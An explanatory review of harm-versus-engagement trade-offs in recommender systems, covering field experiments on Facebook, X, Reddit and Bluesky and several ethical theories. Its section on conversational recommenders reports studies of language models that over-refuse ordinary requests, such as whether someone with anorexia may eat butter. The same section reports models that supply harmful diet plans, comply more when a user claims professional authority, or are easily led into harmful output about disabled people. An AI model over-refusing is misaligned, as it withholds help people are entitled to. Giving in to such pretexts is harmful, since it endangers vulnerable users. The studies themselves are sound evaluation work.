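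In the earlier example, a run of strict fitness videos raised the share of recommendations a user accepted from 80% to 90% and his chance of harm from 1% to 2%. By the formula, the videos are the better choice only if λ is below 10. But a system that doesn't account for the change in his tastes will recommend them at any λ, because it predicts that he will pick fewer things on his own and that his chance of harm will therefore fall to 0.5%.

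Chee and colleagues prove that the obvious fix, alternating between choosing recommendations and predicting their effect on tastes, can go wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. In this method, the system finds the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, works out how those recommendations would change his tastes, finds the best recommendations for the new tastes, and so on. Because the system treats tastes as fixed whenever it chooses, λ drops out every time, and the system adapts to the damage without acting to prevent it.

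Their own method works out how a small change in the recommendations would shift the user's eventual tastes, and includes that shift when it chooses. They tested it on 100 users and 100 popular films in each of five genres, counting a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. They set λ to 100. The table gives the results for the genre with the largest gain over random recommendations and the one where the method helped least:

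| Method | Sci-fi: accepted | Sci-fi: harm | Fantasy: accepted | Fantasy: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates changes in taste | 81.2% | 3.7% | 64.9% | 3.4% |
| Takes turns | 74.2% | 5.5% | 66.2% | 3.4% |
| Assumes fixed tastes | 74.9% | 5.4% | 60.3% | 4.0% |
| Random recommendations | 38.5% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 8.2% |

In sci-fi, anticipating changes in taste increased clicks and cut harm by about a third compared with assuming fixed tastes. In fantasy, it did no better than taking turns. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 77%" is relative to random recommendations, which no company would use. Because the changes in taste were simulated, a platform that wanted to use the method would first have to measure how quickly and in which direction its real users' tastes change.

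### When to recommend nothing

All these rules can include the option of showing nothing. If that option counts as zero benefit and zero harm, a penalty ranks it above any item with a negative score. If A is the only item available, the system shows nothing once λ is above 2.5. The zero stands for whatever the person would do without a recommendation, so the company needs some idea of what that is.

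Uğurel and Yabe give exact rules for the two cautious filters in their simulated city:

- Recommend an outing only if the chance that its enjoyment outweighs the cost of the trip is at least α.
- Recommend an outing only if its expected regret is at most ε. Regret is the value of the best outing available minus the value of the recommended one.

Suppose a museum across town has a 60% chance of being worth the trip and a nearby café has an 80% chance. A standard recommender might suggest the museum because people rate it highly. With the threshold α set to 0.7, the system can't suggest the museum, but it can still suggest the café. It makes no suggestion only when no option meets the threshold.

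Besides leaving fewer residents worse off, both rules raised the average value of an outing:

| | Average value of an outing | Occasions without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 100% |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 33% |
| Chance of a worthwhile trip at least 0.6 | 0.231 | 62% |
| Limit on expected regret | 0.242 | 45% |
| Recommender that knows each person's preferences | 0.377 | 41% |

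The two rules closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and the one with perfect knowledge. The paper reports two thirds, which doesn't match its figures. Making the rules stricter did not always help. As α rises, the remaining recommendations improve but become rarer, and at 0.9 the system recommended nothing, which left residents with their own choices. The limit on regret also worked best when it was loose. Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a single best level of strictness. Their simulation had two peaks, at α = 0.3 and α = 0.6, but the difference between them is small enough to be noise, given only five runs.

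Recommending nothing helps in this city because people's own choices are tolerable. In the model by Chee and colleagues, people's own choices are the only source of harm, so a recommender that recommended nothing would cause the most harm. A map app can probably withhold a doubtful restaurant without doing much harm, but if a video app stops recommending videos at midnight, one person may go to bed while another goes to a gambling site.

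### Helpfulness and refusal in conversation

Recommenders built on language models take requests in conversation, so people can tell them things that clicks would never reveal, such as a fear of guns or a history of self-harm. The system can also refuse a request, so its designers have to weigh helpfulness against caution.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, give the example of someone with a severe phobia of firearms who wants a film for an eight-year-old girl, with a heroine who fights monsters. *Resident Evil* has the heroine and the monsters, but also plenty of guns. *Coraline* would be a better choice. To test how well systems handle such cases, they took film requests from Reddit and matched each one with one of 20 sensitivities. They then scored how risky each film was for a person with that sensitivity:

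risk = the larger of (weighted severity of the film's content, specific trigger)

The severity score runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings for content such as violence and profanity. The trigger is 1 if the film contains something the person wants to avoid, such as the death of an animal, and 0 otherwise. Mild content elsewhere in the film can therefore never offset a trigger. Any film with a risk of 0.66 or more counts as a violation.

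| | Violations in the top five | Reddit's suggestions found in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 13.8% |
| Small Llama model, before training | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Same model, after safety training | 1.2% | 11.1% |

The safety training penalized violations more heavily near the top of the list. Hao and colleagues first put relevance, safety and list length on a common scale by dividing each by its own standard deviation. This stops one signal from dominating the others, but it doesn't determine how much relevance to give up for safety, since one standard deviation of relevance isn't necessarily worth one of safety.

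The paper concludes that safety improved without any loss of relevance. Training did improve the model on both, but the trained model found about a fifth fewer of the films that Reddit users had suggested than GPT-5.2 did. It also had an advantage because it was trained on the same risk scores that were later used to grade it. Human raters who checked 150 cases from two other trained models agreed that violations were rare, at under 0.5%. But in a separate check of 50 test cases, people found that the supposedly safe reference films respected the person's constraint only 74% of the time, so the scores miss many violations.

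A conversational system often doesn't know that the person is vulnerable. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first without and then with a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone with a low income, heavy debts and a chronic illness, the average rating fell from about 5 without the profile to about 3 with it. Including five facts about the person in the question raised the latter rating to almost 4. The study did not check the ratings against human experts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

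When people do disclose a vulnerability, the system may become too cautious in the wrong place. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, sent 11,712 prompts about food to three small open-weight models. Some included a warning sign, such as a disclosed eating disorder or a claim to be asking for a friend. The table shows how often each model refused outright:

| Request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
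|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no warning sign | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Restrictive, no warning sign | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with a warning sign | 94% | 46% | 46% |
| Restrictive, with a warning sign | 83% | 97% | 70% |

Gemma nearly always refused to tell a person with anorexia whether she could eat butter, but it would give almost anyone a meal plan of 1,000 calories a day, including a person with anorexia who didn't mention it. Less familiar names for eating disorders also seemed to trigger weaker safeguards, and Qwen complied much more often when the user claimed professional authority.

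A clinician who co-authored the study reviewed 268 of the answers and rated every outright refusal as safe. These ratings judge a single reply, without considering what the person does next. Someone with anorexia who asks about butter may take a refusal as a no. Clinicians consulted for the study cautioned that a good response needs empathy as well as safety. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on the views of users and mental health professionals, also treats refusals as capable of both harm and good.

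Training that rewards only safety pushes a model towards refusing, much as a very high λ pushes a feed towards C. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested this with an agent that searches the web before it answers. Trained for both safety and helpfulness, the agent refused fewer than 15% of 300 prompts designed to detect excessive caution. Without the reward for helpfulness, it refused more than twice as often.

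An evaluation therefore has to count both kinds of failure. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does so for 21 language models. It found that they strongly suppressed harmful output about racial and religious groups but could much more easily be made to produce it about disabled people, a difference that overall safety scores conceal. *HELM* (Mehta, 2026) tries to stop high scores from hiding low ones by multiplying a recommender's scores on five dimensions and taking the fifth root, instead of averaging them. This makes little difference in practice. GPT-4 did well on everything except fairness, where it scored 3.12 out of 5, and its total was 3.91, compared with 3.95 for an ordinary average. None of the five dimensions measures harm to the user.

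A conversational recommender has options that a fixed list of videos lacks. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether recommenders can restrict or redirect an unsafe request as well as refuse it. A system could tell the person with anorexia that butter is fine to eat and suggest talking to her treatment team about meals, without giving her any numbers to count. Pucci and colleagues occasionally saw a worse compromise, in which the model advised seeing a specialist and then supplied the diet plan anyway.

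## How much engagement does reducing harm cost?

### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The more people a post had reached, the more likely users were to call it bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and tested a feed that demoted the posts users were most likely to call bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. The results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary.

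The team then tried a weaker demotion of a larger set of posts. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

Demoting many posts slightly can reduce engagement less than demoting a few posts heavily. A post moved down a few places falls behind posts that people were almost as likely to engage with, so the company loses very little engagement, whereas a long drop puts it behind much less engaging posts. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, demoting 100 posts by 40 places loses 100 × 40² = 160,000 units of engagement, while demoting 400 posts by 10 places loses 400 × 10² = 40,000. The second option loses a quarter as much for the same total number of places, but it may leave the worst posts near the top of the feed.

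Roose and colleagues give no figures for either test, so outsiders cannot work out how many visits Facebook would have lost for each objectionable post that people no longer saw. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told them that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". This may well be true, since a company that cared only about use would not have run the tests. But Facebook could still choose between two versions of a change based on how much people use the site. Osborne did not mention that the first version had failed on sessions.

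Facebook also had concerns other than lost visits. Staff had built a system to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rules but attract many hateful comments. Two people told the reporters that Facebook limited the system to groups after policy staff found that using it on pages would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that. He said the system could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that attackers could reduce a page's reach by filling it with abuse.

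### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Researchers outside the platforms have since measured how much engagement falls when harm is reduced. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 742 people, most of them recruited through Twitter ads. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group, without telling them when the hiding began.

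A model estimated what share of people would find each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid everything with a score above 0.3, which removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies in people's browsers and cut average toxicity by 73%. (One of the researchers gives the threshold as 0.2 in a summary for ProMarket, an economics publication.)

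Compared with the control group:

- An index of nine engagement measures fell by 0.054 SD.
- Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%.
- People saw 27% fewer ads a day on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter.
- They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit.
- Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

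Facebook showed each participant 2.3 fewer ads a day, which comes to about 1.5 cents in lost revenue at the price the researchers use ($6.72 per thousand views). For the 172 million American users that Allcott and colleagues counted, that would be nearly $1 billion a year. The real figure could be quite different, because the participants were heavy desktop users and advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed.

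Some of the time that users stopped spending on Facebook went to its competitors. A company may therefore lose more user time if it alone hides toxic posts than if every platform does, because users can switch to platforms that still show them.

Hiding posts also leaves people with less to read, which could reduce use whatever the posts contain. To check whether toxicity itself attracts people, the researchers showed posts to 4,120 people in an online survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they earned nothing extra for doing so.

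Lower use does not show that people were worse off without the toxic posts. As Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out, someone may hate seeing a vicious post and still be unable to resist reading the replies.

Their survey gives this argument partial support. The researchers asked people how much money they would want for a future task reading similar posts. People seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence is only suggestive. They wanted about the same for a post with swearing as for a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. A filter that treats swearing and hatred alike will therefore remove some things people enjoy.

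### Moving hostile posts up and down

Hiding posts is drastic, and much of what a toxicity filter catches isn't political. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of politically hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X installed an extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment.

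The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, and changed people's feeds for a week. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the person's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Relative to the control group, ratings rose by 2.1 points among people shown fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 points among those shown more. Both margins of error are wide, and the first effect could be from 0.2 to 4.1 points. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed and more during the hostile one. These differences were about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but they did not appear in a survey about the whole week.

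This experiment found an effect on affective polarization where Meta's 2020 experiments found none, possibly because it selected posts for their hostility and Meta's did not.

It is less clear whether the calmer feed reduced use. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), reported no significant effect on time, sessions, likes or reposts. But ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* and The Decoder, a technology news site, report from the published version that people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged with the posts they did see at slightly higher rates.

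A null result here would be weak evidence of no effect, because with about 360 people per group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only effects of 0.21 SD or more. That is nearly four times the fall in engagement that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found. Seven days is also too short to show whether people stop coming back.

In the earlier version, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than milder ones. If that holds generally, X could replace hostile political posts with milder ones and lose little engagement. This result seems to conflict with the finding that toxic posts make people open the comments, but both could be true if people open the comments to read the arguments without liking or reposting anything.

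### An engagement feed without extra engagement

The social network Bluesky allows custom feeds, so researchers can design the whole ranking instead of rearranging an existing one. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third, which the team calls "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the few extreme users who post a great deal.

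The university's two accounts of the study differ on how this third feed worked. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the team made no "top-down decision about content itself". The difference matters to a company that wants to avoid judging what people write, because it could limit each account's share of the feed without doing so.

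Northwestern University reports that ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, relative to the chronological feed. (Kellogg Insight gives 57.3% for political posts after the election.) People with the engagement-based feed also overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

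Brady concludes that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping people engaged "may be overstated". The result for enjoyment supports him, at least among Bluesky's left-leaning users. The result for engagement supports him less than it appears to, because people with the engagement-based feed did not post, like or share significantly more than the others, so replacing it could hardly have reduced engagement much. Facebook's and Twitter's own rankings do increase use, since people on chronological versions spent less time there or saw fewer posts. A company that replaced a ranking like these could lose far more engagement than was lost by replacing the one the researchers built.

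### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test of alternative rankings so far. The participants were 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension left some people's feeds unchanged and gave everyone else one of five rankings. Three of these came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. Most of the five rely on bridging, which favours content that people on opposing sides both value, or on qualities that such content tends to have.

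- Uprank Bridging moves posts and comments up if they show curiosity, compassion, reasoning and similar qualities.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moves insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defy expectations, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
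- Diverse Approval replaces political posts with others that a language model expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

The second ranking has a simple value model:

score = average of six constructive qualities − ½ × average divisiveness − ½ × average toxicity

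Suppose one post scores 0.6 for constructive qualities, 0.4 for divisiveness and 0.2 for toxicity, and another scores 0.4, 0 and 0. The first ranks higher if only constructive qualities count. The penalties for divisiveness and toxicity lower its score to 0.3, below the second post's 0.4. The formula has no term for engagement, although the platform's own ranking still determined which 50 or so posts the extension could rearrange.

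The table shows the effect of each ranking compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
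| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The changes in time look negligible because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browsers the extension could observe. As percentages, the pooled effects are decreases of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and an increase of 11% on X.

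The claim in the paper's subtitle, that polarization can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits the result for X but not those for Facebook and Reddit. The survey-based ranking that Meta researchers tested raised sessions by 0.030%, and a company that measures gains that small will not ignore a 7% drop in time spent.

The pooled figures for time are also misleading. They are almost identical to the paper's estimate for the two Uprank Bridging rankings combined, probably because the control group's assigned start dates matched only those two. An average of all five rankings, weighted by the number of people in each, gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.11 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. That would make the rise on X about 4% instead of 11%. Time on X fell by about 17% with Diverse Approval, which isn't visible in the average.

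### How much less polarized?

The polarization index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The pooled estimate is a fall of 0.027 SD, but the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.051 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards their own side and the other averaged about 40 points on the 100-point thermometer, and it narrowed by 1.5 points. On its own, the 1.5-point change falls just short of statistical significance.

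The gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 points undoes two and a half years of growth. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the yearly growth is small next to a gap of 40 points. The reduction seems to come from people feeling both slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, and not everyone would count the second change as a benefit.

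People in the experiment also became slightly more trusting of others in general. There was no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, designed to inform people, did not improve their scores on a test of telling true headlines from false ones.

The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If no ranking had any effect and the ten tests were independent, at least one result would still be significant 40% of the time. A difference in polarization as large as the pooled one would occur by chance in roughly 2% of experiments, which is too often to pass a strict correction for ten outcomes. The decline in reported experience would pass that correction, so the evidence that the rankings made social media slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

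Both results come from an unusual group. Recruiters screened more than 250,000 people to find participants who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Most of those who left early did so before any ranking had changed, and survey response rates after that were similar across groups, so comparing the groups is still fair. But people willing to keep a research extension for months may also be more willing than most to put up with a worse feed.

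The treatment was also weaker and shorter than "six months" suggests. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Because of technical delays, some rankings began in early September and others in October, and three of them did not change Facebook until 21 October. By the final survey in January, participants had seen a changed feed for between three and four and a half months.

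The pooled result does not show which platforms mattered. When the researchers exclude everyone who had used X before the changes began, the fall in polarization shrinks to 0.015 SD and is no longer significant. Excluding only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week leaves it at 0.027 SD. The experiment therefore leaves open whether changing Facebook and Reddit alone would reduce polarization.

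### Is harm cheap to reduce?

Jonathan Stray, who led the experiment, takes the result for X as a reminder that companies are not always on the Pareto frontier between what is good for business and what is good for society (Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*). A company that is not on the frontier can reduce harm without hurting its business. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking increases engagement compared with a chronological feed, but it could still be far from the best possible ranking. Four of the five rankings in the experiment raised time on the site, which would have been unlikely if X's ranking had already maximised it.

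A company could easily miss such an opportunity, since its engineers can test only a few combinations of weights. X may also have had a goal other than time on its website, such as replies or app use, in which case the extra minutes may not have mattered much to it. They may not have mattered much to users either, if people had to scroll further to find what they came for. Stray writes that the team does not know why X differed from the other two platforms.

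A less hopeful reading is that the changes that barely reduce engagement do so because they achieve little. Facebook's weaker demotion did not reduce sessions, but it left more objectionable posts in the feed. Even a company that is exactly on the frontier can reduce harm slightly with almost no loss of engagement, for the same reason that moving a post down a few places loses little. Suppose a mild demotion prevents 5% of harmful views and reduces sessions by 0.05%. If the harm prevented grows in proportion to the strength of the demotion and the loss of sessions grows with its square, a demotion four times as strong prevents 20% of harmful views and reduces sessions by 0.8%, sixteen times as much. A test that can detect only losses above 0.1% would miss the mild version's effect on sessions. That result would not show that the strong version also has no effect, or that the company had been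 careless.

Both readings fit part of the evidence. X was probably off the frontier, at least for desktop users, because a small reduction in harm at the frontier should lower engagement slightly, not raise it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the best candidate for a change that would have reduced harm on X without reducing engagement. On Facebook, the same ranking reduced time spent by about 7%, and hiding toxic posts in 2022 reduced it by 9%. These losses are large for a company that depends on advertising, and nobody has shown that they would fade.

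Stray expects such a ranking to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted it for everyone, because it would reach phones, change friends' feeds too and give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. Other interventions, such as a single conversation or video, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points on the same thermometer, but their effect wears off, while a company can keep a ranking running indefinitely. The prediction of a larger effect is plausible but untested. A full launch could also reduce engagement more, because a ranking that makes people close Facebook sooner on their computers may do the same on their phones.

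It is also unclear how much a small reduction in polarization helps. People worry about affective polarization partly because it may lead to political violence or make compromise impossible. In this experiment, the gap in warmth narrowed slightly, but neither empathy nor support for violence changed.

### When two benefits conflict

Reducing harm may also worsen users' experiences. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants answered the Neely index's questions about good and bad experiences on each platform, and their combined answers worsened by 0.038 SD. The decline was larger among Democrats (0.050) than among everyone else (0.015).

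Add News lowered polarization the most and also worsened people's experience the most. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often unpleasant to read, and that posts which contradict people's beliefs can be too. A woman who sees a report on the other party's immigration plans among her cousin's holiday photos may become less hostile to that party's supporters and still enjoy her feed less. Some rankings may also have pushed out posts that people valued. The team had little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand, so poor design may explain some of the decline.

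A better design might avoid the conflict. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization about as much as Add News without a significant decline in experience, although the difference in experience between the two was barely significant. On Bluesky, a less divisive feed was also more enjoyable after the election. These two rankings mostly made hostile posts or loud accounts less prominent, while Add News put articles into people's feeds that they had not asked for. People may welcome fewer insults more than they welcome extra news.

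People spent about 12% more time on X with Challenging Stereotypes, but they reported worse experiences across the three platforms, and the experiment detected no reduction in polarization.

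## What do ethical theories say about trading benefit against harm?

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a new ranking that would give each of a million users two more enjoyable minutes a day but lead five of them to relapse into an eating disorder for a year. The company knows both figures and can either launch the new ranking or keep the old one.

Each of the million would gain about 12 hours over the year, which adds up to almost 1,400 years. Averaged over all users, the chance of a relapse is 1 in 200,000. Philosophers disagree about which of these numbers matter.

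### Adding everything up

Utilitarians choose whatever produces the most welfare in total, and they count everyone's welfare equally. Suppose an extra minute is 1 unit better than whatever the user would otherwise have done with it, and a relapse makes every waking minute 10 units worse:

benefit = 1,000,000 people × 2 minutes × 365 days × 1 = 730 million units

harm = 5 people × 960 minutes × 365 days × 10 = 17.5 million units

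The benefit is about 42 times the harm, so a utilitarian would launch the new ranking. But the benefit depends on what people would otherwise have done. If they would have spent the two minutes on something almost as enjoyable, each minute might be only 0.02 units better. The benefit would then fall to 14.6 million units, and a utilitarian would keep the old ranking.

Most people accept such trades elsewhere. A country could save lives by limiting all cars to walking pace, but none does, because the delay to everyone else would be too great. Numbers also seem to matter in emergencies. If a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, nearly everyone thinks he should save the five swimmers on one rather than the single swimmer on the other. John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), but few philosophers have agreed with him.

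John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. A woman can reasonably endure a painful operation to gain years of health, because she will be the one who has those years. In the invented case, no single person gets the 1,400 years. Each person gets at most 12 hours, and someone else is ill for a year as a result. Even if one of the five died and lost 50 years worth 10 units a minute, that would add only 175 million units of harm, and the total benefit of launching would still exceed the total harm. Utilitarians answer that the million are separate people too, and that each of them loses something if the company doesn't launch.

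Milano's *Evaluating recommender systems* also identifies two practical problems with adding up benefits and harms. First, the people a recommendation affects may not match the users the system has on record. For example, the parents who nurse a girl through her relapse may have no account. Second, there may be no neutral way to compare the interests of different groups, such as viewers and advertisers.

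A utilitarian designer would use a weighted penalty. If benefit and harm are measured in the same units of welfare, the weight λ is 1.

### Extra weight for people who are worse off

Prioritarians also add up benefits and harms, but they give a benefit more weight the worse off the recipient is. Derek Parfit set out this view in *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes two of Parfit's cases that support the theory. In the first, a patient called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. Doctors can spare either Blue or the others, and most people would spare Blue. In the second, everyone faces 100 days. Doctors can remove either all of Blue's pain or 10 days of everyone's, and it seems right to help everyone. The doctors can remove almost the same amount of pain from each person in both cases.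 Parfit's explanation is that in the first case Blue would otherwise be much worse off than the others.

The five relapses would need about 42 times the weight to outweigh the benefit in the original sum. A prioritarian could defend such a weight, but then the company could launch the same ranking if it entertained two million people instead of one million. Giving the worst off absolute priority avoids this, but then even a trivial loss to them would outweigh any gain to people slightly better off.

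Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different objection to prioritarianism in 2009. Suppose a choice affects only one woman, and a gamble is slightly better for her on average than the safe option. A friend who cares only about her welfare would take the gamble on her behalf. A prioritarian might refuse because they give extra weight to the bad outcome, even though nobody else has a competing claim.

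The priority view implies that a feed should penalize harm more heavily when the viewer is vulnerable. It also gives extra weight to some benefits. Two pleasant minutes would count for more if the viewer were housebound and lonely than if they had a full life.

### Why a million small benefits may not add up

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks whether an act can be justified to each person it affects. He argues that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. People may object only on their own behalf, so their complaints cannot be added together.

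In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a technician, Jones, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because his complaint about being left in agony for an hour is far stronger than any viewer's complaint about missing part of a match.

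The strongest complaint against launching the new ranking is about a year of illness, while the strongest complaint against not launching it is about 12 lost hours of mild enjoyment. On this view, launching is therefore wrong whether the ranking benefits a million people or a billion. The company could explain to any of the million why they had to do without the extra minutes, but it could justify the illness to the five only by saying that many other people had enjoyed themselves.

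Scanlon's view has trouble when the burdens are closer in size. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) criticised its ban on combining different people's complaints. In one example based on his discussion, we can spare either one person 100 years of agony or a million people 100 years minus a day of it. If we compare complaints one by one, we should spare the single person, which seems absurd.

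Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now agrees that barring all aggregation was a mistake. In his revised view, a person who objects to a principle must consider everyone else's reasons, and those reasons can add up if they are relevant to the decision. This gives the right answer in the rocks case, which is to save the five swimmers rather than the one. The single swimmer's reason to want rescue balances that of one of the five, but nothing balances the reasons of the other four.

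Scanlon still thinks the viewers' enjoyment should not count against Jones's agony. But whether a benefit is relevant depends on more than its size. The station should consider how many people are watching when it schedules routine maintenance, even though each viewer would lose just as much if the station stopped to free Jones. Similarly, a video service could count its viewers when it picks a night to update its servers, but not when it decides whether to risk a relapse.

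The revision makes the view more plausible but less informative. Scanlon has no general account of when a benefit is relevant and accepts that this is itself, broadly speaking, a moral question. Weighing two minutes of amusement against a year of illness looks easy. But if the new ranking slightly relieved a million people's loneliness, the company could not use the theory to determine whether that benefit was relevant.

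The natural design rule here is to cap the harm to any one person, though under Scanlon's revised view a company could still add up benefits and harms of similar seriousness.

### When nobody knows who will suffer

The company could reply that it is offering everyone 12 hours of enjoyment in return for a 1 in 200,000 chance of a relapse, rather than sacrificing five particular people.

Some contractualists accept this kind of argument because they judge a policy ex ante, by what each person can expect before anyone knows who will suffer. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) is the best-known defence of this view. The alternative is to judge ex post, by how people's lives turn out. Driving shows why the ex ante view is attractive. A man killed by a careful driver would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, so judging ex post seems to give him grounds to reject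 driving altogether. But at the start of his life, he could expect to gain far more from cars than he risked.

If all the users in the invented case face the same risk, each can expect to gain 730 units and lose 17.5, so nobody has a good objection in advance, and the verdict is the same as the utilitarian one. But only people who have been ill before can relapse. Suppose that 2,000 of the million users have had an eating disorder. They bear all the risk, which is 1 in 400 for each of them, and each can expect to lose 8,760 units and gain 730. They can reasonably object before the launch.

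It also matters whether the company can identify these users. Many people would accept officials letting ambulances speed to hospital, even if one pedestrian is killed for every five patients saved. Far fewer would order a driver not to brake for a pedestrian in front of him, even if braking meant that five patients on board would die. Recommenders work by distinguishing between users, so if a company's system can detect that a woman lingers on dieting videos, the company is more like the driver, who can see the pedestrian, than the officials, who don't know who will be hit.

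Some contractualists reject the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has implications its supporters could not accept, and that contractualists should judge risky decisions ex post. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why the victims of a risky practice deserve compensation. Most of us would think the company owed the five people something, but it is unclear why it would if the launch was a fair gamble.

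The two ways of judging risk also matter when a company chooses between safeguards. Suppose one safeguard removes the whole risk for this app's 2,000 vulnerable users and prevents five relapses. Another, on an app where everyone is equally at risk, lowers a million people's risk by 1 in 100,000 and prevents ten. If the company can afford only one, utilitarians choose the second, but ex ante contractualists choose the first because each vulnerable user has more at stake. John (2014) discusses this conflict between saving the most people and saving those most at risk in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, and concludes that ex ante contractualism captures many of our intuitions about it but may not fit all of them.

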